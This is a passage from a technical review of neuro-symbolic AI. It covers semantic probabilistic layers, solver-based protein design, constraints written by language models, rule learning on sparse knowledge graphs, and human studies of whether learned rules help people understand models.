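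| Bart–Lisa only | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| Lisa–Maggie only | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.056 |
| None | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.014 |
| Bart–Maggie only | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.006 |

The best valid answer accepts all three pairs, including Bart–Maggie. If the score for Bart–Maggie falls to 0.1, the best valid answer accepts only Bart–Lisa, with a score of 0.162. Because the pairs must be decided together, the system then rejects Lisa–Maggie, even though the network still scores that pair at 0.8.

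For n people, this rule produces n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 constraints when the order of a pair doesn't matter, or almost 500 million for a thousand people. Even ten people form 45 pairs, which allow 35 trillion combinations, of which 115,975 are valid. A layer like SPL needs a circuit that covers the whole group, and a larger group needs a new circuit. This adds to the computation that rule templates already require for grounding.

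### A solver at prediction time

A solver can search for one good valid answer without first compiling all of them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually of 20 types, and a protein designer needs a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. This is a useful test for a solver because the best choice at one position depends on the choices at many others.

Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design*, divide the work between a neural network and the solver toulbar2. For every two nearby positions i and j in the target shape, the network outputs a 20 × 20 table that scores each possible pair of amino acids. The score of a whole sequence s is the sum

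```
E(s) = Σ E_ij(s_i, s_j)     over pairs i < j
```

and lower is better. The solver searches for the sequence with the lowest score that satisfies the designer's constraints. The search is NP-hard. The system, EffieDes, can use exact algorithms, which handle complex constraints but may be slow, or a faster approximate one for large proteins. Training avoids the full search by using an approximation based on local choices.

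The designer can change the constraints without retraining the network. In one test, Defresne and colleagues limited a protein to seven, six or five types of amino acid, without specifying which types. No known protein of this compact kind uses so few. With the limit of seven, a separate structure-prediction model predicted that 99 of 100 designs would fold very close to the target shape.

The main experiment started with a protein that joins with copies of itself to form rings of six. The aim was to design two versions that would join with each other but not with themselves. ProteinMPNN, a widely used neural method, chooses amino acids one at a time and cannot revise earlier choices. In bacteria, 12 of 14 EffieDes pairs joined, compared with 2 of 10 from ProteinMPNN. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

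In a second experiment, the only EffieDes design tested bound to a coronavirus variant, while all eight ProteinMPNN designs failed. This shows that EffieDes can work, but one design is too few to estimate how often it does.

The solver can guarantee only properties of the sequence, such as that a protein uses seven types of amino acid. Whether the real molecules join depends on how accurate the network's scores are, and two of the 14 pairs the solver chose failed.

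### Constraints written by language models

All these methods need someone to write the constraints. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write them from a description in plain English. The benchmark has 18 tasks, including Sudoku, driving and the Warcraft routes. The researchers told each model which variables to use and what they meant, then compared the outputs its formula allowed with those allowed by a correct one.

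They scored the formulas by F1, which falls both when a formula allows invalid outputs and when it excludes valid ones. These are results for four of the 11 models, averaged over several prompts and output formats:

| Model | F1 | Valid outputs allowed | Formulas with syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.786 | 83.8% | 7.8% |
| gemma4-31b | 0.706 | 78.2% | 3.9% |
| qwen3-8b | 0.372 | 42.3% | 30.6% |
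| mistral-nemo | 0.053 | 15.4% | 62.8% |

On a harder set of 85 scheduling and other combinatorial problems, gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.324. Detailed descriptions raised the average F1 across models from 0.330 to 0.455, so the user still needs to know the domain well. Python code for a constraint library worked much better than formulas in ordinary text. All the models had open weights, so the best commercial models may make fewer errors.

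The best setup did better than the averages. With a detailed prompt and the best format, gpt-oss-120b wrote a usable formula for all 18 tasks, and 16 were equivalent to the correct one. Two smaller models failed to write a usable formula for six and seven tasks, respectively.

Bortolotti and colleagues then trained SPLs with the generated formulas. Accuracy was usually close to that of SPLs trained with expert formulas, but on one task F1 fell by 0.09 even though the two formulas were equivalent. Random variation in training or a differently shaped circuit could explain this, so small differences are weak evidence of a formula's quality.

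### Wrong and over-strict constraints

A constraint that is too loose does less harm than one that is too strict. For the Warcraft routes, gpt-oss-120b's formula allowed 1.75 times as many outputs as the correct one, and F1 fell by only 0.03. The network can learn from the data to avoid the extra outputs, at least on inputs like those in training. But for a task about patterns of shapes, qwen3-8b's formula allowed only 2% of the valid outputs, and F1 fell by 0.11.

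An SPL can never predict an output that its constraint excludes, however strong the evidence. If a database uses `father` for legal parents, some children have two fathers, and an SPL with the "exactly one father" rule cannot predict the correct answer for them. A training example with two fathers then has probability 0 and an infinite loss, so the mistake is easy to find if the training data include such a family. Designers should therefore count how many known examples break a rule before enforcing it. With semantic loss, the data can outweigh a mistaken rule, and Lazzari and colleagues recommend a small penalty when the knowledge is unreliable.

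Marra and colleagues stress that a guarantee protects users only if the formal rule captures what they want. A driving example from Bortolotti and colleagues illustrates how easily the two can differ. Their rule is meant to let a car drive on if it has a green light and nothing is in its way, and they write it as

```
(green and clear) implies forward
```

This formula forbids the car from waiting at a green light when the road is clear, but allows it to drive through a red light. A safety rule would reverse the implication to "forward implies (green and clear)". An SPL would enforce either version perfectly.

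### What users can read at prediction time

Logic Tensor Networks and semantic loss apply the rule only during training, so the trained model makes predictions as an ordinary network does. A user can check whether an output satisfies the rule, but "Ned is not the father because Homer is" would be an unfaithful explanation unless tests showed that the network works that way.

If an SPL keeps q and c separate, a user can compare its best answers with and without the constraint. In the sibling example, this shows that the rule changed Bart–Maggie from no to yes. As with a DeepProbLog proof, the explanation covers only the logical step. Some SPLs merge q and c into a single circuit to save computation, which leaves no unconstrained answer to compare.

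CCN+ allows a more detailed trace because its layer changes one output at a time. The trace could show that the layer raised `ancestor` from 0.3 to 0.8 because `father` was 0.8. A complete explanation would also include the order in which the layer processes the outputs, since another order would have lowered `father` instead.

A solver lets users test alternatives. A protein designer can force a different amino acid at one position, rerun the search and see how much worse the best score becomes. Because the score is a sum over pairs, the designer can also see which pairs account for the difference. Defresne and colleagues used such sums to separate the forces within each protein from those between neighbours in the ring.

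## Learning when relational data are sparse

A constraint about parents is only useful if the database records enough of them, and large databases have many gaps. *StruProKGR* (Guo, Guan and colleagues, 2025) cites 2014 figures showing that 71% of the people in Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, had no recorded birthplace and 75% had no recorded nationality. Whether rules help when data are scarce depends on what is scarce, though supporters of combined models often argue that they do. For example, *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) states that adding knowledge can make learning substantially more data-efficient.

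### Four kinds of sparsity

| What is scarce | Example | What suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Someone has labelled only five pairs of people as grandparent or not | The networks and weights that training has to set |
| Facts per thing | The database records nothing about Bart except that he is a person | Rules, because their conditions fail, and GNNs, because Bart has no neighbours |
| Facts per relation | The database has only three `godparent` facts | Rule learning, because three cases may be a coincidence, and the vector for `godparent` |
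| Negatives | Nobody records who is not Bart's father | The training target and the scores of learned rules |

With only 300 pairs of digits, DeepProbLog did much better than a plain network because its hand-written rule needs no labels. But such a rule is useless for a person whose facts are missing. Guo and colleagues distinguish missing facts from rare relations. A relation can be rare because few such facts exist in the world, so the database may still be complete.

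### How missing facts break proofs

Suppose the database records each true fact with probability q, independently of the others. A proof that uses k facts survives only if the database has all of them:

```
P(proof survives) = q × q × ... × q  (k times)  =  q^k
```

If q is 0.7, a proof with two facts survives with probability 0.49 and one with three facts with probability 0.34, so the grandparent rule finds about half of all grandparent relationships and a great-grandparent rule finds about a third of its own. A conclusion with several proofs is more likely to be found. For example, we can infer that Abe has a grandchild if Homer's record survives along with Bart's or Lisa's, which has probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.64.

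Missing facts also make a rule harder to learn. Consider the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, and take 1,000 true grandparent pairs, each with one linking person. Suppose a database records each `parent` and `grandparent` fact independently with probability 0.7. On average, it contains both `parent` facts for 490 pairs, and 343 of these pairs also have a recorded `grandparent` fact. A learner that treats unrecorded facts as false gives the rule a confidence of 343/490 = 0.7, although the rule is always true. For the other 147 pairs, the rule correctly predicts a missing `grandparent` fact, which recovers 147 of the 300 that are missing.

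Gaps in real data are rarely independent. For example, a famous family may have complete records and an obscure one none. If 70% of families have complete records and the rest have none, 70% of the two-fact proofs survive instead of 49%. However, the rule can't recover any of the missing `grandparent` facts, because the `parent` facts it needs are missing from the same families.

Some benchmarks create sparsity by deleting facts at random. FB15K-237-10% keeps a tenth of the training facts in FB15k-237, so only about 1% of two-fact proofs remain. Guo and colleagues' method, StruProKGR, combines many unreliable paths to compensate. If two paths lead to the same answer with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, the basic formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. The method also gives less credit for repeats of the same path and adjusts for paths that tend to be right together. It trains no network weights,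 and it outperformed earlier path-based methods on five sparse benchmarks. An explanation must list all the paths and their weights, because no single path accounts for the score.

### Filling the gaps with vectors

Embedding models represent each thing and each relation as a vector, and score a fact from these vectors. In TransE, the vector for the first person plus the vector for the relation should be close to the vector for the second person. Suppose the database records that Homer is Lisa's parent but not that he is Bart's, and training produces these vectors:

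```
homer = (0, 0)        parent = (1, 0)
lisa  = (1, 0.1)      bart   = (1, −0.1)
```

Lisa is close to homer + parent because the data record Homer as her parent. Bart is close to it because he has the same address and school as Lisa, and the model must place both children near the point that fits those shared facts. Each child is 0.1 away from homer + parent, so the missing fact that Homer is Bart's parent gets the same score as the recorded one, and the grandparent rule can now use it.

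However, the recorded facts don't guarantee that the new one is true. If Bart's classmate Milhouse lives on the same street and his vector is (1, 0.2), a model with a loose threshold would infer that Homer is his parent and Abe his grandparent. A system can still truthfully report that it combined a recorded fact about Abe and Homer with an estimated fact about Homer and Bart. But the source of the estimate is hard to identify, because Bart's vector depends on everything the model learned during training.

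Embeddings become unreliable for entities with few facts. In tests limited to such entities, *A Hybrid Model for Learning Embeddings and Logical Rules Simultaneously* (2020) found that the embedding model RotatE performed poorly, while a model that learned embeddings and rules together did significantly better.

### Expert rules as gates

When labels are scarce, an expert can supply rules instead. Das, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Guided Learning of Column Networks*, add such rules to a column network, a 2017 relative of the GNN that averages the vectors of each thing's neighbours. One of their rules helps to classify medical articles by type of diabetes:

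```
prefer type2(Y) if hasword(X, "fat") and hasword(X, "obese")
    and cites(Y, X)
```

After each pass through the training data, the method checks the probability p that the network gives to the preferred label. In the next pass, it multiplies the signals that reach article Y's hidden units from its own previous layer and from the matching citation by a gate:

```
gate = exp( α · (1 − p) )
```

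The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much to trust the expert. With α = 1, the gate is 2.23 if the network gives the preferred label a probability of 0.2, and 1.05 if it gives 0.95. The rule therefore has the most effect when the network disagrees with it. Articles that match no rule have a gate of 1, which changes nothing.

The gate strengthens signals regardless of which label they support. The model must still learn during training to turn the stronger signals into the preferred label, and its final prediction can contradict the rule. The explanation "Type 2, because it cites an article about obesity" is therefore plausible but would need testing.

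Das and colleagues compared the network with and without advice on diabetes articles, debate posts, corporate messages and tweets about disasters, using 3% to 48% of the data for training. Advice improved the results at every sample size on three datasets, and mainly at small sizes on the corporate messages. Four rules were enough for nearly 20,000 diabetes articles. However, in a separate test with 24% of the data, both networks eventually reached the same score on the diabetes articles and the tweets, so the rules mainly made training faster there. The researchers used only the plain column network as a baseline, so the experiments don't show whether gates work better than other ways of using the same rules.

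They also reversed the preferred labels in the debate rules to see what bad advice would do. With α at 0.2 or 0.4 it did little harm, but higher values lowered performance. The main experiments used α = 1, so the setting that produced the gains is also the one most exposed to an expert's mistakes. (The paper also gives the training labels a weight of 1 − α. This would be zero in the main experiments, so the description can't be complete.)

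### The low-label Citeseer test

Barbiero and colleagues tested relational concept bottlenecks with fewer labels on Citeseer, the citation dataset with six topics. The table gives accuracy as a percentage:

| Model | All labels | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | 68.3 | 66.0 | 46.5 | 7.7 |
| Relational bottleneck, linear predictor | 67.2 | 66.0 | 57.1 | 16.9 |
| Relational bottleneck, deep predictor | 66.9 | 64.1 | 56.6 | 12.3 |
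| Relational bottleneck, learned rules | 66.9 | 66.4 | 52.3 | 16.5 |

They conclude that relational bottlenecks generalise better when data are scarce. The last column can't support this, because guessing at random among six topics would be right 16.7% of the time, and the GNN scored only 7.7. Its score did not vary between runs, which suggests that it gave every paper the same label, from a small class.

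Such a collapse is surprising. The standard Citeseer split has 20 labelled papers per topic, so a quarter of the labels should leave about five, and ordinary GNNs usually do far better than guessing with that many. The 46.5% is also low for about ten labels per topic. The bottleneck models' inputs changed too. With half the labels or more, these models started from vectors produced by a GNN trained on the same data, but with a quarter they started from the raw word features. A fault in training or in how the researchers removed the labels seems more likely than a real limit of GNNs.

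The result with half the labels is more credible, since the rule learner beat the GNN by almost six points, which is more than the variation between runs. But the two bottleneck models without learned rules did even better, so the rules probably don't explain the gap. Barbiero and colleagues suggest that predicting the topics of neighbouring papers as an intermediate step keeps the model from overfitting.

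Their test with few concept labels is more convincing. With only five labelled examples per concept, the rule learner scored 98.1 on rock-paper-scissors and 90.6 on Tower of Hanoi, compared with 98.8 and 100.0 when it had all the labels. However, these tasks have few concepts, and the learner still had the labels for the final answers.

### AnyBURL

Rule learners for knowledge graphs need no labels beyond the recorded facts. AnyBURL, a widely used rule learner, takes random walks through those facts, such as from Abe to Homer to Bart, and turns them into rules by replacing the names with variables. It estimates each rule's confidence from a sample of cases and keeps learning until it reaches its time limit. To answer a query, it scores each candidate by the confidence of the best rule that derives it, so that rule is a faithful explanation of the score.

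Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, ran AnyBURL for an hour on several graphs. On FB15k-237 it produced about six million rules, far too many to read. On WN18RR it produced about 70,000, but the 64 that made the most correct predictions in training gave an MRR of 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set. Stopping AnyBURL when it had found about 64 rules gave only 0.131. A list short enough to read can therefore be quite accurate, but only if the system learns many more rules and then selects the best.

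Embeddings do not have a clear advantage over the rule learner AnyBURL. In Barbiero and colleagues' comparison, ComplEx-N3, a strong embedding model, has an MRR of 0.48 on WN18RR and 0.37 on FB15k-237. AnyBURL's scores were 0.496 and 0.332. AnyBURL did relatively better on WN18RR, the sparser graph, which has about two training facts per entity, compared with about 19 for FB15k-237. The graphs also differ in how regular their relations are, so this doesn't mean that sparsity favours rules.

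*Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison. Each cell shows how often the right answer came first, then how often it came in the top ten:

| Model | Family | Kinship | UMLS (medical concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 88.5% / 94.9% | 52.4% / 91.5% | 67.4% / 72.5% |
| RotatE | 77.4% / 93.2% | 50.2% / 94.1% | 63.9% / 94.0% |

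AnyBURL ranked the right answer first more often on all three graphs, but on UMLS it left more than a quarter of the right answers out of the top ten. This is probably because AnyBURL can't score an answer that no rule derives, whereas an embedding scores every possible answer. Missing facts make this problem worse because a rule can't derive an answer without the facts it depends on.

Combining learned rules with GNNs can help, though the gains may be small. In 2023, *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* compared AnyBURL, which learns rules, with NBFNet, a GNN, on 12 graphs whose entities did not appear in training. NBFNet scored higher on 11 of them, although AnyBURL had only ten seconds to learn. Adding AnyBURL's rules to NBFNet raised its score from 64.4 to 68.7 on the remaining graph, but by less than a point on nearly all the others.

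### Models pretrained on other graphs

A pretrained model can work without training on the local data. ULTRA, the best-known one for knowledge graphs, builds a second graph whose nodes are relations. It links two relations if they share an entity, and records whether that entity comes first or second in each. For example, `parent` has a link to itself because Homer comes second in `parent(abe, homer)` and first in `parent(homer, bart)`. *Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) explains that such models mark the relation in the query with ones and all the others with zeros. The network can then describe every relation by its position relative to the query. ULTRA has no weights for particular relations, so a pattern it learned from `parent` can also apply to `manages` in a company.

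This should help with rare or entirely new relations, and published scores are consistent with that. *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?* (2025) reports an MRR for ULTRA of 0.383 on a graph where a quarter of the facts used new relations, and 0.444 on one where all of them did. The graphs differ in other ways, but the scores at least don't collapse as the share of new relations grows. Missing facts remain a problem because ULTRA still relies on the new graph's facts and can't pass messages along unrecorded links.

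Much of this transfer does not require a specialised design. In *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary*, Pradel (2026) turned every fact into a node linked to the two entities it relates and to an unnamed node for its relation. An ordinary GNN trained for 30 minutes on one graph of 4,245 facts averaged 0.356 on 40 other graphs without further training, compared with 0.373 for ULTRA. On the 13 graphs least related to either model's training data, they scored almost the same, 0.361 and 0.362. Newer specialised models, such as TRIX and Flock, have reported scores up to 0.03 higher than ULTRA's on some of these tests. AnyBURL's scores come from different graphs, so they can't be compared with these to show which approach is more accurate.

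Neither ULTRA nor Pradel's network outputs a rule with its prediction. If someone explains a prediction in terms of parents and children, they are using labels that the network never received.

The Relational Transformer needs no further training on a new database, but it still depends heavily on past labels. In *Parameter-Free Encoders Remain Viable for RDB Foundation Models*, Xu and Wipf (2026) suggest that it mainly learned that linked rows tend to have the same label. In some databases linked rows tend to have opposite labels, and Xu and Wipf prove that a fixed model can't always infer from one row's neighbourhood which pattern applies. A model that also receives labelled examples from the new database can infer the pattern from them.

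RDBLearn, the flattening system described earlier, works this way and has no pretraining on databases. In Xu and Wipf's tests, it was the best open model overall on six benchmarks, and it beat the closed models on four. Wipf helped to develop RDBLearn. The results are encouraging for anyone with labelled rows but too little data or computing power to train a model. They provide little evidence about databases with no labels.

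Pradel made a first attempt at that harder case. A network pretrained on three knowledge graphs received two new databases with no labels, column names or cell values. It predicted which row another row points to far better than an untrained network did. Networks pretrained on a single graph failed. Pradel presents the result as preliminary.

### "Everyone has two parents"

Missing facts are a particular problem for constraints. Under the closed-world assumption, all four people in the original family database violate "everyone has two parents", because Homer, Bart and Lisa have one recorded parent each and Abe has none. If a larger database records each parent fact with probability 0.7, the rule holds for only 49% of people, while 42% have one recorded parent and 9% have none.

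With this rule, a semantic probabilistic layer would give the incomplete records an infinite training loss. If the layer had to fill in the missing parents instead, it could choose only among people in the database. Marge isn't in it, so Bart's second parent would have to be Abe, Lisa or Bart himself. Even perfect records would not solve the problem, because any finite family tree has an earliest generation whose parents are not in it.

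The rule "nobody has more than two parents" is much safer, since deleting facts can never break it. Chiatti and colleagues describe checking a model's predictions against such limits afterwards and removing those that break them. This also works for rules about types, such as "only people can be parents". But removing predictions can't add a missing parent.

A rule about how many facts should exist is still useful for finding gaps. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) defines recall as the number of recorded facts divided by the number of true ones. Bart has one recorded parent out of two, so the recall for his parents is 50%. Once someone adds Marge, recall reaches 100%, and the system can use the rule to conclude that nobody else is Bart's parent, which provides negative examples that the database lacked.

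### What to assume about a missing fact

Unlike the closed-world assumption, an open-world reading treats a missing fact as unknown, so Bart no longer violates the two-parent rule. But as Razniewski and colleagues point out, a system that relies only on recorded positive facts can then never answer "no". A query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens returns nobody, because any winner might have an unrecorded US citizenship. Similarly, a rule learner without negative examples has no evidence against a rule that makes everyone a parent of everyone else.

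A soft weight is a compromise that penalizes a record with one parent without ruling it out. This works well for occasional errors. Here, half the people break the rule in the same direction, so the penalty keeps pushing the model to invent parents. A weight learned from the data will reflect how often people record parents, not how many parents a person has. Das and colleagues showed that a low weight can limit the damage from wrong rules, but they didn't test true rules on incomplete records.

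Another option is to estimate a rule's confidence in a way that allows for missing facts. AMIE, a rule learner from 2013, assumes that if a person has at least one recorded value for a relation, the database has all of them. If there is no recorded value, it assumes nothing. Take the rule that people are citizens of the country where they were born, and 100 people with known birthplaces. Suppose 20 have a recorded citizenship of that country, 5 have only a different one, and 75 have none:

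```
standard confidence               = 20 / 100       = 0.20
partial-completeness confidence   = 20 / (20 + 5)  = 0.80
```

The second figure is better if the 75 people resemble the other 25. But the assumption fails for people with several citizenships when the database has only one of them. The assumption also makes no difference to some rules. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) gives an AnyBURL rule that drugs interacting with tachycardia also interact with hypotension. The rule held in the records for 150 of 238 drugs. If both conditions use the same relation, all 238 drugs have at least one recorded value for it. AMIE's method would therefore count the other 88 as counterexamples, even if nobody had tested them for hypotension.

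A system can also learn where a database is complete. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) used AMIE to find rules such as "if someone has no recorded citizenship, their citizenship data are incomplete". Razniewski and colleagues report that combining several such signals gave F1 scores of 90% to 100% on nine of ten relations. Marriage was the exception because it is hard to tell whether someone has had another spouse. The method addresses the lack of negative examples, but it needs labels showing whether some people's records are complete.

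Eiter and colleagues tested partial-completeness confidence as a way of choosing which AnyBURL rules to keep. They kept 1% of the rules, selected either by this confidence or by support, the number of correct predictions in training. In the table, coverage is the share of test queries for which the rules derived the right answer, and the MRR is for those queries only:

| Graph | Coverage, chosen by support | Coverage, chosen by partial completeness | MRR, chosen by support | MRR, chosen by partial completeness |
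|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 72% | 6% | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FB15k-237 | 89% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| CoDEx-L | 85% | 8% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| YAGO3-10 | 94% | 54% | 0.53 | 0.76 |

The high-confidence rules were very accurate when they applied, but they rarely did. A rule that has applied only three times and been right each time gets a perfect score. Some of the rules' accuracy may also come from covering only the easier queries.

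When Eiter and colleagues kept 10% of the rules, partial-completeness confidence did slightly better than standard confidence on all five graphs they reported, so allowing for missing facts helped. Selecting rules by support did better than either on four of the five. They propose combining confidence with support, so that a rule must be both accurate and widely applicable, but have not yet tested this.

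## Whether people understand and benefit from rule explanations

A sound rule tells a user exactly what a network will do whenever its conditions hold, but only if the user can apply it. Chiatti and colleagues describe the rules that systems such as AnyBURL learn as "expected to be humanly interpretable". Experiments can test that expectation, though they may measure quite different things:

- Understanding the rule: can someone work out from a family tree that the grandparent rule holds for Abe and Bart?
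- Predicting the model: can they tell which pairs the model will label as grandparents in a new family?
- Deciding better: do they make fewer mistakes in their own work, such as tracing the heirs to an estate?

If a network relies on surnames, someone who applies the grandparent rule perfectly will still mispredict the network.

### Applying a learned family rule

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard called ultra-strong machine learning. To meet it, a system must teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would by studying the data alone. To measure this, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying the program.

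Their first experiment involved 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in the logic programming language Prolog. The students received a family tree and programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each program called its target `p`, so the students had to work out what `p` meant. They answered seven questions per program, such as whether `p` held for a particular pair.

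Some versions used an invented predicate, `p1`, which meant "parent". This shortened the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three:

```
p(X, Y) if p1(X, U) and p1(U, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
```

The invented predicate helped less than the researchers expected. They report a benefit only for the great-grandparent program, and only when `father` and `mother` also had meaningless names and students answered the questions before naming the program. The gain was about 1.6 points out of 7 (p = 0.09), and chance could easily produce one such result among so many combinations. The invented predicate saved little or no text in the other programs.

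Scores differed more clearly between students who could give the program a correct name and those who gave a wrong one:

| Program | Correct name: students | Correct name: score | Wrong name: students | Wrong name: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 46 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 23 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 18 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 39 | 3.08 |

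The link between naming a program and understanding it doesn't prove that names cause understanding, since a student who already understands a program can name it more easily. Asking students to think of a name first did not raise their scores, but supplying familiar predicates such as `father` made the programs easier. The ancestor program was the hardest although it has only four short rules, so length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. It was probably hard because one of its rules refers back to `p` itself.

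In the second experiment, the researchers disguised the grandparent problem as made-up chemistry. Metagol, an ILP system, learned the correct rules from a few examples. The researchers asked 22 students to do the same. Only 13 tried to write rules, and one of them succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases, then 5.24 after seeing Metagol's rules. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules from the start, averaged 4.33, so practice doesn't explain most of the gain.

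The first score is surprisingly low, since guessing on the five yes-or-no questions should earn 2.5 points on average. Many students probably left questions unanswered, so part of the gain may come from having a procedure to try. The experiment is good evidence that people trained in logic can apply a short rule they couldn't discover themselves. It is much weaker evidence about doctors or chemists, and it involved no neural network.

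### Correct rules that made people play worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, tested whether learned rules could teach a strategy. They disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or three with the same resource. An ILP system learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. This is the two-move rule, slightly simplified:

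```
win2(A, B) if move(A, B) and pairs(B, me, 2)
    and pairs(B, opponent, 0)
```

A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. A move that gives a player two pairs wins because the opponent can block only one. The three-move rule is to make one pair, which the opponent must block, and then reach a two-move win. Writing it out in full takes seven rules.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine examples, and then faced the original positions again, rotated and flipped. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct. Half of them also received text and pictures generated from the learned rules. The researchers recruited 90 online workers and analysed the 58 with middling initial scores, 29 in each group. The effect of an explanation is

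```
effect = accuracy with explanations − accuracy with examples alone
```

The explanations improved play in two-move positions (p = 0.028), made no difference in one-move positions and made play worse in three-move positions (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which sets two conditions. The first is that people must be able to learn the rules. If each rule follows one of m templates and has up to j conditions, and there are p predicates to choose from, the number of possible programs with n rules is roughly

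```
m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

In the Island Game, m is 4 and both j and p are 2. That gives 1,024 possible programs with two rules, about a million with four and 34 billion with seven. Participants' written descriptions of their strategies suggested a limit of about two rules for the online workers and four for a small group of students. The three-move strategy exceeds both limits.

The second condition is that using the rule takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The researchers estimate effort by adding up the symbols in every fact a person must keep in mind. By this measure, `parent(abe, homer)` scores 9, with 1 for the predicate and 3 + 5 for the letters in the names. The one-move rule fails the condition because it amounts to "make a move that wins", which players already know. The measure is crude, since shortening Homer's name to H would lower the score without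 making the reasoning easier.

The results fit the window but can't independently confirm it, because the researchers estimated its limits of two and four rules from the same trial. After correction for the three kinds of position, the harm is still significant at the 5% level, but the benefit is not. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute to players' experience and the complexity of the explanations.

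Even so, the harm matters for claims about explanation because the three-move rule was correct. The researchers suggest that people learned only part of it. Someone who remembers "make one pair" but not what must come next may choose a move that the opponent can simply block.

### Teaching order and explanations in prose

One way to keep within people's limits is to teach a complicated procedure in parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applied this to merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones. It reports results for 79 online workers, who used a balance to sort fruit by weight. Those who learned merging before sorting did significantly better at sorting than those who learned sorting first.

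Explanations generated from learned rules had no significant effect on either task. The cognitive window predicts this for merging, because the learned rule was no easier to carry out than solving the problem directly. But each group had only about 20 people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Among people who learned merging first, the share of test answers that resembled merge sort was 2.5% with explanations and 10% without.

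In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to replace hand-written explanations with prose from language models. The task was to choose the most informative test for finding one fault in an electrical circuit. With eight suspects, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single suspect from the rest gives 0.54 bits. An ILP system learned a strategy for choosing tests, language models put it into words, and separate language model calls rated the results.

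The trial compared 40 people who learned from examples with feedback, 62 who also received the generated explanations, and 42 who received short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in a sorted list. Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those given expert explanations did better on circuits than those in the other two groups. This comparison was exploratory and averaged about 19 people per group.

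The language models had rated the generated explanations above hand-crafted templates from earlier studies, so their ratings did not predict what people would learn. The models also gave high scores to some explanations that ignored how the circuit was wired. The researchers caught those errors before the trial, but the errors show that translating a faithful rule into prose can produce an unfaithful explanation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may write shorter and more accurate explanations.

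Controlled trials of relational explanations remain rare. The 2025 paper cites only three earlier cases in which learned logic programs successfully taught people. In one of them, the sorting trial, explanations did not significantly raise scores. Muggleton and Schmid took part in all three and in the 2025 study, so independent replications would be valuable. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central aim for AI systems that do science, and that different scientists may need different explanations. It cites the 2018 experiment with students as its evidence that such learning is possible.

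### Drug-repurposing rules and expert opinion

In biomedicine, researchers more often ask experts to judge explanations than test whether the explanations help. Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues (2024), in *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery*, used AnyBURL to find new uses for existing drugs. The researchers work for Healx, a company that looks for such treatments. One learned rule is

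```
treats(X, Y) if binds(X, A) and activates(B, A)
    and in_trial_for(B, Y)
```

In words, drug X may treat disease Y if X binds to a gene activated by another drug that is in a trial for Y. Each way of satisfying the rule produces a path through the knowledge graph, and there were far too many paths for anyone to review. AnyBURL's rules generated 156,254 for approved Parkinson's drugs alone. Many were uninformative, such as one that connected an antibiotic to cystic fibrosis through cataracts and the broad category "rare genetic disease".

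Drug-discovery scientists reviewed the rules and marked those that could provide biologically relevant evidence. An automatic filter then kept every marked rule and reduced the Parkinson's paths to 34,738. This suggests that the filter preserved what the experts wanted, but it doesn't show that they found the remaining paths useful. For two candidate drugs for Fragile X syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, the filter left 249 and 324 paths, which the researchers consider manageable.

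Other models, which did not use the knowledge graph, had first proposed those two drugs. AnyBURL had to predict them too, so the paths can explain its predictions, but they don't show why the other models chose the drugs. The researchers compared the paths with gene activity in treated mice and found many matches. But one drug blocks the enzyme made by the gene *PDE4D*, and that gene's activity rose. The researchers suggest that the body was compensating. They may be right, but if a rise and a fall can both support a path, the comparison is a weak test of it. The comparison also tests only whether the path is biologically correct, so it can't show whether the path is faithful to a model.

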